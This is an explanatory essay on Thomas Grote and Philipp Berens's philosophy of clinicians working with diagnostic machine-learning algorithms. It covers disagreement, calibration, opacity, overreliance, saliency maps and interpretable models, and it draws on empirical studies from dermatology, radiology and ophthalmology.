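# Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens on clinicians and algorithms as collaborators

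## Doctors against algorithms: the 2020 paper and its problem of disagreement

In 2022 the journal *Bioethics* published *How Competitors Become Collaborators*, an article by the philosopher Thomas Grote and the machine-learning researcher Philipp Berens about doctors who make diagnoses with the help of an algorithm. Grote and Berens ask why a doctor might rely too much on the algorithm, and what would have to change on both sides for the two to work well together. Grote, who recently moved to the Technical University of Nuremberg, works on the philosophy of machine learning, mostly as it relates to medicine. Berens is Professor of Data Science at the University of Tübingen and directs the Hertie Institute for AI in Brain Health. Their earlier paper on medical algorithms, published in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2020, centres on a doctor whose diagnosis differs from the algorithm's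 and who has no good way to tell which one is right.

### How an image classifier learns

Most of the algorithms in this debate are image classifiers, which take a medical image and output a diagnosis. Older diagnostic software followed rules that experts wrote to link symptoms to diseases. In machine learning, a training procedure instead finds a pattern that connects examples to their known answers.

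In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016), a team mostly at Google, describe how they trained a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, the damage that diabetes does to the retina. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees graded 128,175 photographs of retinas, and each photograph received three to seven grades. The network is a mathematical function that turns the brightness of the pixels into a severity grade, using 22 million adjustable numbers called parameters. For each photograph, the training procedure compares the network's grade with the doctors' grade and changes the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, the network also gives accurate grades for photographs not used in training.

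The network outputs a probability of disease between 0 and 1, and someone has to choose the cut-off for referring a patient. With a strict cut-off, the network caught 90.3% of the diseased images in one test set (its sensitivity) and correctly passed 98.1% of the others (its specificity). A looser cut-off raised sensitivity to 97.5% and lowered specificity to 93.4%. A majority vote of ophthalmologists determined the "right answer" for each image, but they often disagreed. All eight agreed on only about a fifth of the images that called for referral. The network's standard of correctness was therefore expert opinion, which matters for the later question of why anyone should trust it.

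A doctor can read a score of 0.8 as "80% certain" only if the network is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its accuracy. In that case, 80% of the cases that score 0.8 turn out right. A network can be good at ranking patients by risk and still be poorly calibrated, because adding a bit to every score doesn't change the ranking. Grote and Berens point out that deep neural networks tend to be overconfident, giving higher scores than their accuracy warrants.

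Another problem is opacity, the difficulty of knowing how or why an algorithm reached its output. Grote and Berens draw on Jenna Burrell, who traces opacity to three sources. A company may keep the workings secret, the doctor may lack the training to follow them, or the algorithm may have millions of parameters that correspond to no reasons a person could state. Regulation and education could in principle deal with the first two, but Grote and Berens regard the third as intrinsic to the technology, since it remains even for an expert with full access. Gulshan and colleagues conceded of their own network that "the exact features being used are still unknown". The best remedy Grote and Berens saw in 2020 was a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that marks the regions with most influence on the output.

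### The contests of 2016 to 2019

Researchers tested these systems mainly by comparing them with specialists. In *Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues (2017) assembled 129,450 images of 2,032 skin diseases and used nearly all the images to develop a network. They then showed at least 21 dermatologists single images of lesions already diagnosed by biopsy, and asked them to choose for each one between treating or taking a biopsy and reassuring the patient. Most of the dermatologists did worse than the network.

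Grote and Berens object that no dermatologist works like this. In a clinic she takes a history, examines the patient, orders tests, perhaps asks a colleague, and revises her opinion as she goes. In the contest she had a picture and a short time to judge it. Esteva and colleagues themselves acknowledged that real diagnosis draws on context beyond the image.

The objection fits that study better than it fits some others. In *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (2018), De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues asked eight experts how urgently 997 eye patients needed referral. Each expert answered twice, at least two weeks apart, once from a three-dimensional retinal scan alone and once with the clinical notes and a photograph of the retina as well. The algorithm, which had only the scan, made the wrong referral in 5.5% of cases. From the scan alone, the two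 best experts came close, at 6.7% and 6.8%, and the other six did significantly worse. With the extra material, five of the eight did about as well as the algorithm. In *Man against machine* (2018), Haenssle and colleagues found a smaller effect with 58 dermatologists and 100 images of possible melanomas. Clinical information raised the doctors' specificity from 71.3% to 75.7%, compared with 82.5% for the network at a matching sensitivity.

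Context helps doctors, as Grote and Berens would expect, but doctors who had it still did not outperform the algorithms in these two studies. Reading notes, however, gives a doctor less to go on than examining a patient or ordering another test. Across a wider set of studies, doctors and algorithms seem to perform about equally. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (2019) covered 82 studies, of which only 14 tested algorithms and professionals on the same sample with data from outside the training set. Pooled sensitivity was 87.0% for the algorithms and 86.4% for the professionals, and specificity was 92.5% and 90.5%.

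A draw is an awkward result for the doctor. If one party were clearly better, she would know which to follow.

### Two diagnoses, each at 0.8

Grote and Berens imagine a clinician assessing a skin condition. She concludes, with a confidence of 0.8, that the patient has disease x. The algorithm returns disease y with a similar score. Should she wake her superior for another opinion? Or would the superior have every right to be angry, since the algorithm had already given a clear answer?

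Philosophers call it peer disagreement when two equally competent judges reach different answers to the same question. When two doctors disagree, the obvious next step is to ask each other for reasons, but an algorithm can supply only a score and perhaps a heatmap.

She also cannot simply compare the two confidence figures, because they may mean different things. Suppose that x and y are the only candidates and equally common, and that clinician and algorithm err independently. If both are well calibrated, her odds of 4 to 1 for x and the algorithm's 4 to 1 for y cancel out, leaving the two diseases equally likely. She would then at least know to look for more evidence. Now suppose the algorithm is overconfident, and only 60% of the diagnoses it scores at 0.8 are correct. The odds become 8 to 3 in favour of x, or about 73%, and she should keep her diagnosis. If she is the overconfident one,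 the same calculation favours y. Grote and Berens say that the best rule would be clear if both sides were well calibrated. As things stand, she can only stick with x or switch to y. The "peer model" that Grote later described with Keeling in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, which adds up the two sets of probabilities, also needs figures on a common scale.

Philosophers disagree about what she should do. According to the Equal Weight View, a person should give a peer's opinion as much weight as her own. According to the Steadfast View, her own belief has a privileged standing and she may keep it. Grote and Berens take the first view to mean that she should defer to the algorithm and the second to mean that she should stay with x, and they declare a stalemate.

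Equal Weight does not by itself imply deference. As the view is usually stated, two peers who are equally confident of opposite answers should both suspend judgement, and a clinician who suspends judgement has not deferred. The conflict is therefore between keeping diagnosis x and having no diagnosis for the moment. As for what doctors actually do, Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, gave general practitioners hypothetical patients and a real cancer risk calculator, and found that on average the doctors weighed the calculator's estimate and their own equally.

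Grote and Berens accept that doctors must rely on others, since modern medicine would be impossible otherwise. To judge when deferring is justified, they use a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who holds that accepting someone's word is proper under two conditions. The speaker must be better placed than the listener, and well enough placed that the claim almost certainly amounts to knowledge. The listener must recognise this and know of no evidence to the contrary. A junior doctor can apply the test to a renowned specialist, but Grote and Berens argue that she cannot apply it to a system that is both opaque and overconfident, because nobody can currently assess how well placed such a system is. Her decision to defer to it therefore "lacks proper epistemic support". They see this as a threat to the clinician's epistemic authority, her standing as someone whose judgement others have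 good reason to accept, because the algorithm leaves her with a new source of uncertainty that she can neither vouch for nor dismiss.

An algorithm's track record gives a clinician some reason to trust it even if she can't see how it works, but its overall accuracy is the wrong figure to use when the two disagree. Suppose the algorithm is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 85%, with two possible diagnoses and independent errors. They will disagree in 22% of cases, and the algorithm will be right in about 61% of those. That still favours the algorithm, but by much less than one might expect from its 90% accuracy, and the advantage could vanish for a patient who looks unlike the training examples. The track record therefore weakens the argument from opacity without defeating it. Good data on past disagreements would help the clinician more than either an overall accuracy figure or a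 heatmap.

In 2020 Grote and Berens also thought it was not yet feasible for a clinician to argue a case through with an algorithm, though it was perhaps conceivable in future. This matters because, according to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning, people are poor judges of their own arguments but good at finding flaws in other people's. A doctor who argues a case through with a colleague is therefore likely to reach a more reliable view.

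### Blame

A clinician may be strongly tempted to defer to the algorithm even without good grounds, because she has to justify her decisions. If she defers and the algorithm is wrong, she can point to its good general record, whereas if she overrides it and is wrong, she can be blamed for ignoring the evidence in front of her. So she has a reason to give up her own diagnosis even when she thinks it somewhat more likely. Giving it up for that reason would be defensive medicine, which means choosing what protects the clinician from blame over what is best for the patient. Grote and Berens add that time pressure makes her less likely to re-examine the case carefully, and that she may start to interpret the evidence to fit the algorithm's answer.

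This argument rests on incentives, so it would be much weaker wherever hospitals and courts blamed doctors just as readily for following a wrong algorithm. Research on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice uncritically, provides some support for the worry. The case also assumes that she reaches her own diagnosis first. Hanhart and Zohar (2026) observe in *When the Algorithm Speaks First* that diagnostic systems increasingly deliver a conclusion before the clinician has formed one, in which case she may have no diagnosis x to defend.

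In the rest of the 2020 paper, Grote and Berens discuss problems that go beyond the single clinician. When an algorithm's treatment recommendation harms a patient, the software firm, the hospital that pressed for the algorithm's use and the doctor who signed off may each have contributed, with none of them fully to blame. If the training data mostly come from one population, errors will affect some groups more than others. A skin classifier, for instance, may do worse on darker skin. Grote and Berens suggest that a second human opinion could become mandatory for patients at such a disadvantage. And because training labels contain judgements about what counts as a disease, a hospital that adopts an algorithm may import another institution's standards without noticing. Grote and Berens do not consider any of these problems a decisive argument against medical machine learning, which they expect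 to offer plenty of opportunities.

### Did they defend deference?

In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) divide the debate into three approaches. The deference approach is that the clinician should adopt the algorithm's answer. The overruling approach, which they find in the EU's AI Act and various medical guidelines, emphasizes the clinician's power to reject that answer. The second opinion approach, from Kempt and Nagel, is to consult another physician whenever the clinician's and the algorithm's diagnoses conflict. Pozzi and colleagues classify Grote and Berens's position as a "milder version" of deference.

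Pozzi and colleagues rely mainly on one sentence. They quote Grote and Berens as holding that, since the algorithm has probably learned from several experts, "deferring would seem like a reasonable choice", but they leave out the next words, "especially for a novice". That omission is fairly minor, since "especially" does not restrict the point to novices. The surrounding text is a bigger problem for their reading. Grote and Berens say just before the sentence that they do not intend to settle the philosophical debate, and just after it that no algorithm will ever be foolproof. Soon afterwards they conclude that deferring lacks proper epistemic support, and they then describe it as a route to defensive medicine. This is hard to read as advice to defer. Pozzi and colleagues are right that Grote and Berens put the algorithm on a similar footing to a human expert and find deference "compelling".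 But Grote and Berens were describing the pressure a clinician feels to defer, and most of their paper is about why that pressure is dangerous.

The two papers also use "epistemic authority" differently. Pozzi and colleagues adopt a strong definition, on which an authority's word gives the listener a reason to disregard her other evidence. They argue that nobody in a hospital, whether doctor or algorithm, should have that status. Grote and Berens had a weaker notion in mind, on which a clinician can have authority while she keeps looking at the evidence.

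Pozzi and colleagues add most with their own imaginary case. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a clot in one of the lung's smaller arteries. Untreated embolisms can kill, but clots this small may not always need treatment, and this patient has kidney disease and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding, which make blood thinners risky. A system called PE-TER, which performs about as well as human clinicians, recommends a full dose. Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient closely without drugs, partly because the patient is stable and afraid of bleeding again.

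Here Dr Parker and the system agree on the diagnosis and may even share a principle, since each recommendation is cautious, one about the clot and the other about the bleeding. They can also differ because Dr Parker has seen and talked to the patient, or because she and the system give the same history a different weight. Pozzi and colleagues argue that such a disagreement is worth having because it can prompt Dr Parker to reconsider and settle on a short course of blood thinners, which neither side had proposed at first. A rule that she must always defer to the system or always overrule it would rule out that option, and consulting a second physician would take time and might produce yet another recommendation. They also warn against taking comfort in agreement, since clinician and algorithm can both be wrong. They conclude that no standard protocol could handle every kind of disagreement.

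The case shows that Grote and Berens's example is narrow, because a doctor can compromise on a drug dose but not between disease x and disease y. However, the story doesn't establish that the short course is better for this patient than either original plan. A halfway dose might bring some of the bleeding risk for only part of the protection. To learn from the disagreement, Dr Parker still needs to know whether PE-TER factored in the earlier bleeding, and how heavily. Pozzi and colleagues acknowledge that the more kinds of evidence such a system can process, the harder it is for her to tell which of them drove the recommendation.

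## Why clinicians may rely too much on an algorithm

In the 2020 paper, a lone doctor has two conflicting diagnoses and no good rule for choosing between them. In *How competitors become collaborators*, Grote and Berens ask what it takes for a doctor and an algorithm to work well together. This question covers more than open disagreement, because a doctor can also follow a wrong answer without noticing any conflict, for instance because she saw the algorithm's diagnosis before forming her own.

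Grote gave a reason for the change of question in a short essay, *Where Algorithms and People Are Allies* (2021). The contests of previous years could show whether specialists or algorithms scored higher on a set of images, but they revealed very little about how specialists decide after reading an algorithm's answer. Grote adds that algorithms and doctors tend to make different mistakes, since algorithms do poorly on data unlike their training data and doctors are bad at calculating risks. Each might therefore catch the other's errors, but the doctor might also adopt the algorithm's.

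Some researchers had already begun to study clinicians and algorithms working together. For *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. The participants sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with help from a neural network. When they saw the network's probability for each diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. Seeing a single probability of malignancy or similar images with known diagnoses didn't improve their accuracy.

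The average does not show how well the participants used the advice. The network's accuracy, averaged over the seven diagnoses, was 77.7%, so someone who copied its top answer every time would have done about as well. In a further test with 155 participants, Tschandl and colleagues altered some of the output so that a random wrong diagnosis was ranked first. Participants had a median gain of 9.5% with the ordinary output but a median loss of 6.3% with the altered output, and even experts did worse. Each test included only two images with altered output, so the size of the loss is a rough estimate, but the participants were clearly following wrong advice.

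Overreliance means following an algorithm's advice when it is wrong. In their abstract, Grote and Berens attribute it to false expectations, miscalibrated uncertainties, non-explainability and the socio-technical context. Details of how each cause works come from Grote's essay, the 2020 paper and other studies.

### False expectations

A doctor who thinks an algorithm is more accurate than it is will follow it too often. The contests encouraged this mistake. Grote recalls that media reports presented the results as a rivalry in which machines would soon replace people, although the studies had not shown that the algorithms would bring any benefit in a clinic.

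An accuracy figure holds only for images like those in the test. Tschandl and colleagues also ran their network on photographs that people at high risk of skin cancer had taken of their own skin. Some were blurry, and some showed types of lesion that were missing from the training data. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9%. A doctor who expected the first figure to hold would have trusted the network far too much. But the network still flagged 95.2% of the patients who had skin cancer, though with many false alarms, so it might have been useful for deciding whom to examine first. The doctor would have needed to know which of its answers to trust, as well as how accurate it was overall.

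It is less clear that doctors follow wrong advice because they think highly of algorithms in particular. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine, who have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case history and a proposed diagnosis, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but the label did not significantly affect the accuracy of final diagnoses among either the radiologists or the other doctors.

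What a doctor says about an algorithm may therefore not show how much she relies on it. But the experiment doesn't rule out false expectations as a cause of overreliance, because both descriptions included the claim that the algorithm's performance record was "on par with experts in the field". If that claim made the doctors too trusting, it would have done so under either label.

### Miscalibrated uncertainties

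An overconfident algorithm can lead a doctor to rely on it too much, as a small change to the earlier example shows. There, doctor and algorithm each reported 0.8 for opposite diagnoses. Suppose instead that the doctor gives disease x a probability of 0.7, while the algorithm still gives disease y 0.8 and the other assumptions stay the same. Her odds for x are 7 to 3 and the algorithm's odds for y are 4 to 1, which combine to 12 to 7 in favour of y, or about 63%, so she ought to switch to y. But if the algorithm's 0.8 should be 0.6, its odds for y are only 3 to 2, and the combined odds are 14 to 9 in favour of x, or about 61%. In that case, the doctor has weighed the reported figures correctly but given up the more likely diagnosis.

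Doctors do seem to respond to such figures. In the skin cancer study, participants were more likely to change their minds when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than it gave theirs. This is sensible if the probabilities are accurate, but it leaves people vulnerable to an overconfident network. It may also help explain the harm in the test with altered output, where Tschandl and colleagues had swapped the probabilities so that a wrong diagnosis could have a very high one.

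Leaving out the confidence score does not solve the problem, because many doctors in the X-ray experiment followed advice that came without any measure of confidence. The doctors felt less sure of their diagnoses when they were wrong, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that an algorithm could help doctors who already have some doubt by displaying the uncertainty of its predictions. In *Second opinion needed*, Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021) complained that developers of medical algorithms often neglected the uncertainty of individual predictions. They argued that, with good estimates of uncertainty, an algorithm could abstain from the cases whose predictions were least certain.

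An algorithm's score doesn't reflect all of the doctor's uncertainty. In *Uncertainty, Evidence, and the Integration of Machine Learning into Medical Practice*, Grote and Berens (2023) point to other sources: the incomplete theory of why deep learning works, the opacity of its decisions, the vulnerabilities of the models and the quality of the medical data behind them. For example, an algorithm could be well calibrated on a hospital's past images but become poorly calibrated when the hospital buys a new camera, and the score would look the same as before.

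### Non-explainability

A misleading score would do less harm if the doctor could see where the algorithm had gone wrong. Grote thinks the main purpose of an explanation is to expose incorrect diagnoses and give the doctor something specific to dispute. Without one, she can only compare the algorithm's conclusion with her own. Grote doesn't think this is easy to fix, because doctors are short of time and the causes of a disease are often too poorly understood for them to judge a proposed explanation. A heatmap can make things worse if a doctor reads it as confirming what she already believes.

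A heatmap shows which parts of an image a network used, but the doctor has to work out whether it was right to use them. In the skin cancer study, the network relied more than usual on the skin around the lesion when it diagnosed pigmented actinic keratoses, which are caused by long exposure to the sun. This skin was a real clue because it is always sun-damaged around these lesions. A doctor might still take the network's use of it for an error, since image classifiers sometimes rely on irrelevant features of the background.

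Opacity cannot be the whole explanation, however. In the X-ray experiment, even the wrong diagnoses came with written findings that the researchers had designed to support them, so the doctors had reasons to inspect and an image to check them against. Yet 27.5% of the radiologists and 41.7% of the other doctors accepted every wrong diagnosis they received, while only 28.3% and 17.3% rejected them all. Some of these doctors might have missed the right diagnosis without any advice, and the experiment had no unaided group for comparison. But the scoring was generous, since a doctor who rejected a wrong diagnosis got credit even if she replaced it with another wrong one. Plausible reasons evidently don't protect doctors from bad advice, and may make it more persuasive.

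Gaube and colleagues suspect that the doctors in their study relied too much on the advice partly because of when they received it. Doctors usually look at a case themselves before asking a colleague. In the study, they received the proposed diagnosis with the case, which may have anchored them to it and led them to search the image for supporting features. Gaube and colleagues suggest that giving advice only on request might help. Looking first may reduce overreliance, but it evidently does not prevent it, since participants in the skin cancer study chose a diagnosis before they saw the network's output and wrong advice still misled them.

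### The socio-technical context

The fourth cause covers the people, rules, equipment and working conditions around the algorithm. Grote and Berens had argued in 2020 that two such factors, time pressure and the fear of blame, push doctors to defer to the algorithm.

An early field study in Thailand shows how much the surroundings can matter. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in 11 clinics that were trying out Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy. The country had about 4.5 million patients to screen and only 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures away, and results could take up to ten weeks. The new system was more than 90% accurate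 in the laboratory and could in principle deliver a result in under ten minutes.

In the clinics, nurses screened dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images because their quality was too low to grade. The system also needed an internet connection, and Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests* reports that each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

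Under the original protocol, every patient with an ungradable image had to see an ophthalmologist. This frustrated nurses when they saw no sign of disease, since the patient might lose a day's work for nothing. The protocol let the software's assessment of an image override the nurse's. This was not overreliance in the strict sense, because the system had given no diagnosis, but it shows that a badly chosen rule can force people to defer to a machine even if none of them trusts it too much. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that the team then changed the rule so that eye specialists first reviewed such images alongside the patient's records.

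The nurses' standing in the clinic mattered too. Beede and colleagues found that most felt able to recognise the disease but didn't know how to grade its severity, and several complained that doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us", one said. They hoped that the system's results would prove them right. Grote worries that algorithms may undermine the authority of doctors, but these nurses expected to gain authority from one. But this authority lasts only as long as the nurse and the system agree, because a nurse whom the doctors already doubt is in a weak position to tell them that the machine is wrong.

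Beede and colleagues did not measure how often nurses followed incorrect results, so their study is better evidence that the setting matters than that clinicians rely too much on algorithms. Despite the early troubles, the technology later performed well in Thailand's national screening programme. In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients in the programme and found an accuracy of 94.7%, similar to that of retina specialists.

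### Why novices are most exposed

Grote says novices are especially likely to drop their own diagnosis for the algorithm's, and both experiments support this. In the skin cancer study, the least experienced participants changed their initial diagnosis in 26.0% of cases, compared with 14.7% for the experts. These novices tended to accept contradictory advice even when they had felt confident. Confident experts gained nothing from the network on average, because they were usually right already. In the X-ray experiment, doctors with less training in reading such images more often accepted every wrong diagnosis.

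Much of this deference is reasonable. A beginner makes more mistakes than an expert, so she should give more weight to outside advice. The least experienced participants in the skin cancer study also gained the most from the network when its output was unaltered. But a beginner lacks the knowledge to spot the cases where the advice is wrong. Two of the X-rays on which wrong advice made a large difference had abnormalities in places that readers are known to overlook, behind the heart and at the tops of the lungs. Unless a doctor knows to check these places whatever the advice, she has little reason to doubt a confident answer.

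Grote also fears that deference could make it harder for a novice to become an expert. He doesn't explain how in the essay, but plausibly people learn to diagnose by committing to an answer and finding out that it was wrong. A trainee who adopts the algorithm's answer finds out only whether the algorithm was wrong. She may work with it for years without acquiring the skill to catch its mistakes.

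This is not inevitable, since clinicians can also learn from an algorithm. The Thai nurses hoped to get better at reading retinas by using the system. Tschandl and colleagues used their discovery about sun-damaged skin to teach medical students to look at the area around the lesion. Among the 189 students in the analysis, the rate of correct diagnoses for pigmented actinic keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%. But researchers who knew what sun damage looks like had to study the heatmaps to find the clue and put it into words. A trainee who sees only a diagnosis and a score would have to discover it for herself.

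## What algorithms and clinicians must each change

A more accurate algorithm would not remove every cause of overreliance, because some lie with the clinician and the clinic. In *How competitors become collaborators*, Grote and Berens identify several "desiderata", or conditions for good collaboration, and describe a "dialectic" between algorithm and clinician. The algorithm is meant to assist the clinician, but the two will work well together only if the clinician also adjusts. The abstract doesn't list the desiderata or specify the adjustments. One likely condition is that explanations take account of clinicians' tacit knowledge, the skill at reading images that they build up over years and cannot fully put into words. Grote (2023) cites the article on this need in *The Allure of Simplicity*.

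### What the pair has to achieve

In the 2021 essay, Grote wrote that explanations should expose an algorithm's errors, let a doctor judge whether the algorithm reached its diagnosis in a reliable way, and teach novices which features of an image matter. He proposed judging explanations by whether they help doctor and algorithm diagnose better together than either does alone, a result known as complementarity.

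An invented example shows how demanding that is. Out of 100 patients, clinician and algorithm are both right about 70, only the clinician is right about 10, only the algorithm is right about 15, and neither is right about 5. Alone, the clinician gets 80 right and the algorithm gets 85, which is also the pair's score if she always defers. If she always picked the right answer when one of them had it, they would get 95. If she rightly overrides the algorithm k times and wrongly overrides it m times, the pair gets 85 + k − m right, so it beats the algorithm only if k is larger than m.

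A clinician who overrides the algorithm in a random half of these 25 cases will on average gain 5 and lose 7.5, for a total of 82.5. That is better than her own 80, but her patients would have done better with the algorithm alone. Being more sceptical does not help by itself, because it raises m along with k. It would only replace overreliance with under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice.

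She needs a sign that appears more often when the algorithm is wrong than when it is right. Suppose the heatmap looks suspicious in 8 of the 10 cases where only she is right, and in 6 of the 15 where only the algorithm is right. If she overrides the algorithm whenever the heatmap looks suspicious, the pair gets 87 cases right. But if the heatmap looks suspicious in 12 of those 15 cases, the same policy gets only 81 right, and she would do better to ignore the heatmap.

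### Heatmaps under test

In *Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (2021), Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, including Berens, checked heatmaps against the judgement of medical experts. They trained 30 networks, some to check photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy and others to check cross-sectional scans for active "wet" macular degeneration, in which fluid collects in or under the retina. They then produced heatmaps with up to 14 methods and compared them with outlines that experts had drawn around the signs of disease in 81 photographs and 52 scans.

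The match depended heavily on the network and the method. The Guided Backprop method did well for both diseases with the two main types of network, but lost its advantage with a newer type. Networks of the same type could also reach the same diagnosis from different evidence. In one photograph, two networks used a pale lesion that three others did not.

The networks relied mostly on small lesions. They made almost no use of some very large haemorrhages, and they detected large pools of fluid by their edges. This was enough to tell whether a patient had the disease, but tissue left unmarked on a heatmap may still be diseased. Ayhan and colleagues therefore advise against using heatmaps to locate lesions.

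In a second test, Ayhan and colleagues replaced parts of each image with random noise, starting with the most important parts, and measured how far the network's disease score fell. On the scans, removing the areas experts had outlined lowered the score only up to a point. Removing further areas the heatmaps had marked lowered it more, so the networks were also using areas the experts had not outlined, including part of the retina called the fovea, the small pit at its centre. Ayhan and colleagues find this medically plausible, because fluid changes the shape of the fovea.

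The study also improved calibration by averaging the outputs of five networks. The resulting probabilities matched accuracy well, which partly addresses the overconfidence that worried Grote and Berens in 2020. However, the comparison with the experts' outlines included only images that the networks had classified correctly, so it can't show whether heatmaps look different when the diagnosis is wrong. The clinician in the example needs that difference to get k above m. Ayhan and colleagues also examined a few scans on which the networks disagreed, and found that their heatmaps tended to differ too. Disagreement among several networks may be a more useful warning than any single heatmap.

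A heatmap can also look convincing without reflecting how the network works. Grote describes an experiment in which Julius Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps from a trained network with those from an untrained one with random parameters, and often found little difference. Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight methods on medical images, and each failed at least one of their criteria. Five failed the test with random parameters on one dataset, and two failed it on another. The same doubt applies even to Guided Backprop. Ayhan and colleagues acknowledge that its heatmaps for everyday photographs do not depend on which kind of object the network is identifying. Its good match with the experts' outlines may therefore partly reflect the structure of the image, as well as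 how the network reached its result.

Grote concludes that heatmaps show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". A heatmap doesn't resolve ambiguity in the area it marks, and an unfamiliar clue can look like a mistake, as with the sun-damaged skin in the skin cancer study. He still considers heatmaps useful for catching gross errors. In one study of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays, many relied on text printed on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders.

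### Models that clinicians can read

Developers could build a model that people can follow from the start, instead of explaining an opaque network afterwards. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for this in all high-stakes decisions. Grote doubts that the simplest of these models, such as decision trees, can match deep networks at reading medical images. He prefers hybrids, which combine a deep network with parts that a person can interpret.

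One type of hybrid, the BagNet, evaluates small patches of an image and combines the results in a simple linear way, so a heatmap of the patches reflects the calculation that produced the diagnosis. Another hybrid, by Alina Barnett and colleagues, assesses lesions in mammograms. Radiologists marked the edges of lesions in some of the training images, and the model learned typical examples from them. For a new patient, it highlights the relevant area and bases its estimate on how closely the area resembles those examples. This comparison gives a radiologist more information than a coloured patch would, and she can dispute it. The radiologists scored 0.91 and the model about 0.84, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

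A less accurate model could still be the better partner. Suppose a readable model gets 82 of the 100 patients right, compared with 85 for the opaque algorithm, but its explanations help the clinician correct eight of its mistakes while leading her to reject only two right answers. Together they would get 88 right. To do as well with the opaque algorithm, she would have to correct three more mistakes than the number of right answers she rejects.

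It is not yet known whether real clinicians gain this much, so Grote defends readable models only conditionally. He notes that nobody had shown that Barnett's model reduces diagnostic errors, or compared it with an unrestricted network. Research outside medicine suggests that people struggle to spot faults even in quite simple models, because they have too much information to take in. The approach may also work poorly for diseases whose signs doctors do not yet understand. Even if readable models turn out to be less accurate, Grote would favour a model that works predictably across hospitals over one that does very well in some conditions and fails badly in others. This supports readable models only if they are more stable, which researchers would have to test in each case.

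### Trusting what works

The philosopher Alex John London thinks the demand for explanations is often misplaced. Doctors have long used treatments that nobody fully understood, and explanations based on incomplete knowledge can mislead. He thinks algorithms should undergo the same tests as other medical interventions, preferably randomised trials, and that doctors can accept the opacity of those that pass.

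Grote agrees that researchers should measure benefits to patients, but doubts that algorithms are enough like drugs for the comparison to hold. A drug's effects often carry over from a trial to other hospitals, whereas an algorithm may do much worse even in another hospital in the same city. Good average results also don't guarantee that the algorithm is right about a particular patient. Grote also thinks London's view leaves the doctor with little to do except defer to the algorithm.

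The point about averages is weak because it applies to drugs too, as Grote recognises. Hospitals could deal with unstable performance by testing the algorithm locally and repeatedly. The worry about deference is more serious if researchers test only the algorithm, because they would learn the 85 in the example but nothing about k or m. But a trial of doctors using the algorithm would measure their combined results directly, even if nobody could explain a single diagnosis. London's standard is therefore compatible with Grote's test for explanations.

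Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a related view called computational reliabilism. They object that a heatmap comes from another process that the doctor cannot inspect, so she needs a reason to trust that process too. This objection is weaker against a BagNet, whose heatmap comes from the same calculation as the diagnosis. Durán and Jongsma would instead base trust on comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, the record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They would also count transparency as an indicator, although they don't think it can justify trust alone. Grote considers the approach promising but too vague, because it does not specify how accurate or robust a medical algorithm has to be.

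Durán and Jongsma also argue that a doctor can be justified in trusting a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to prevent the infection. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must keep weighing the options, and discussing them with patients, however good the algorithm becomes. They want doctors to learn the limitations of the models they use, without having to understand the algorithm fully.

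### Explanations from the developers

A clinician can learn a model's limitations only if its developers disclose them. *Putting explainable AI in context* (Theunissen and Browning, 2022) calls for an "institutional explanation", in which the people who design and deploy an algorithm tell doctors what it is for, how they tested it, where it is likely to fail and when they will check it again.

Their main example is a program that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Doctors found this absurd, because asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The prediction was correct, but only because hospitals treated patients with asthma sooner and more intensively. A hospital that treated them less because of the prediction would have removed the care that lowered their risk. Theunissen and Browning argue that a list of the most important factors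 would not have cleared up the confusion, since it would only have named asthma. The doctors needed to know that the predictions were for patients receiving the usual care. Still, such a list would have been more useful than Theunissen and Browning allow, because a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk would at least know what to ask the developers.

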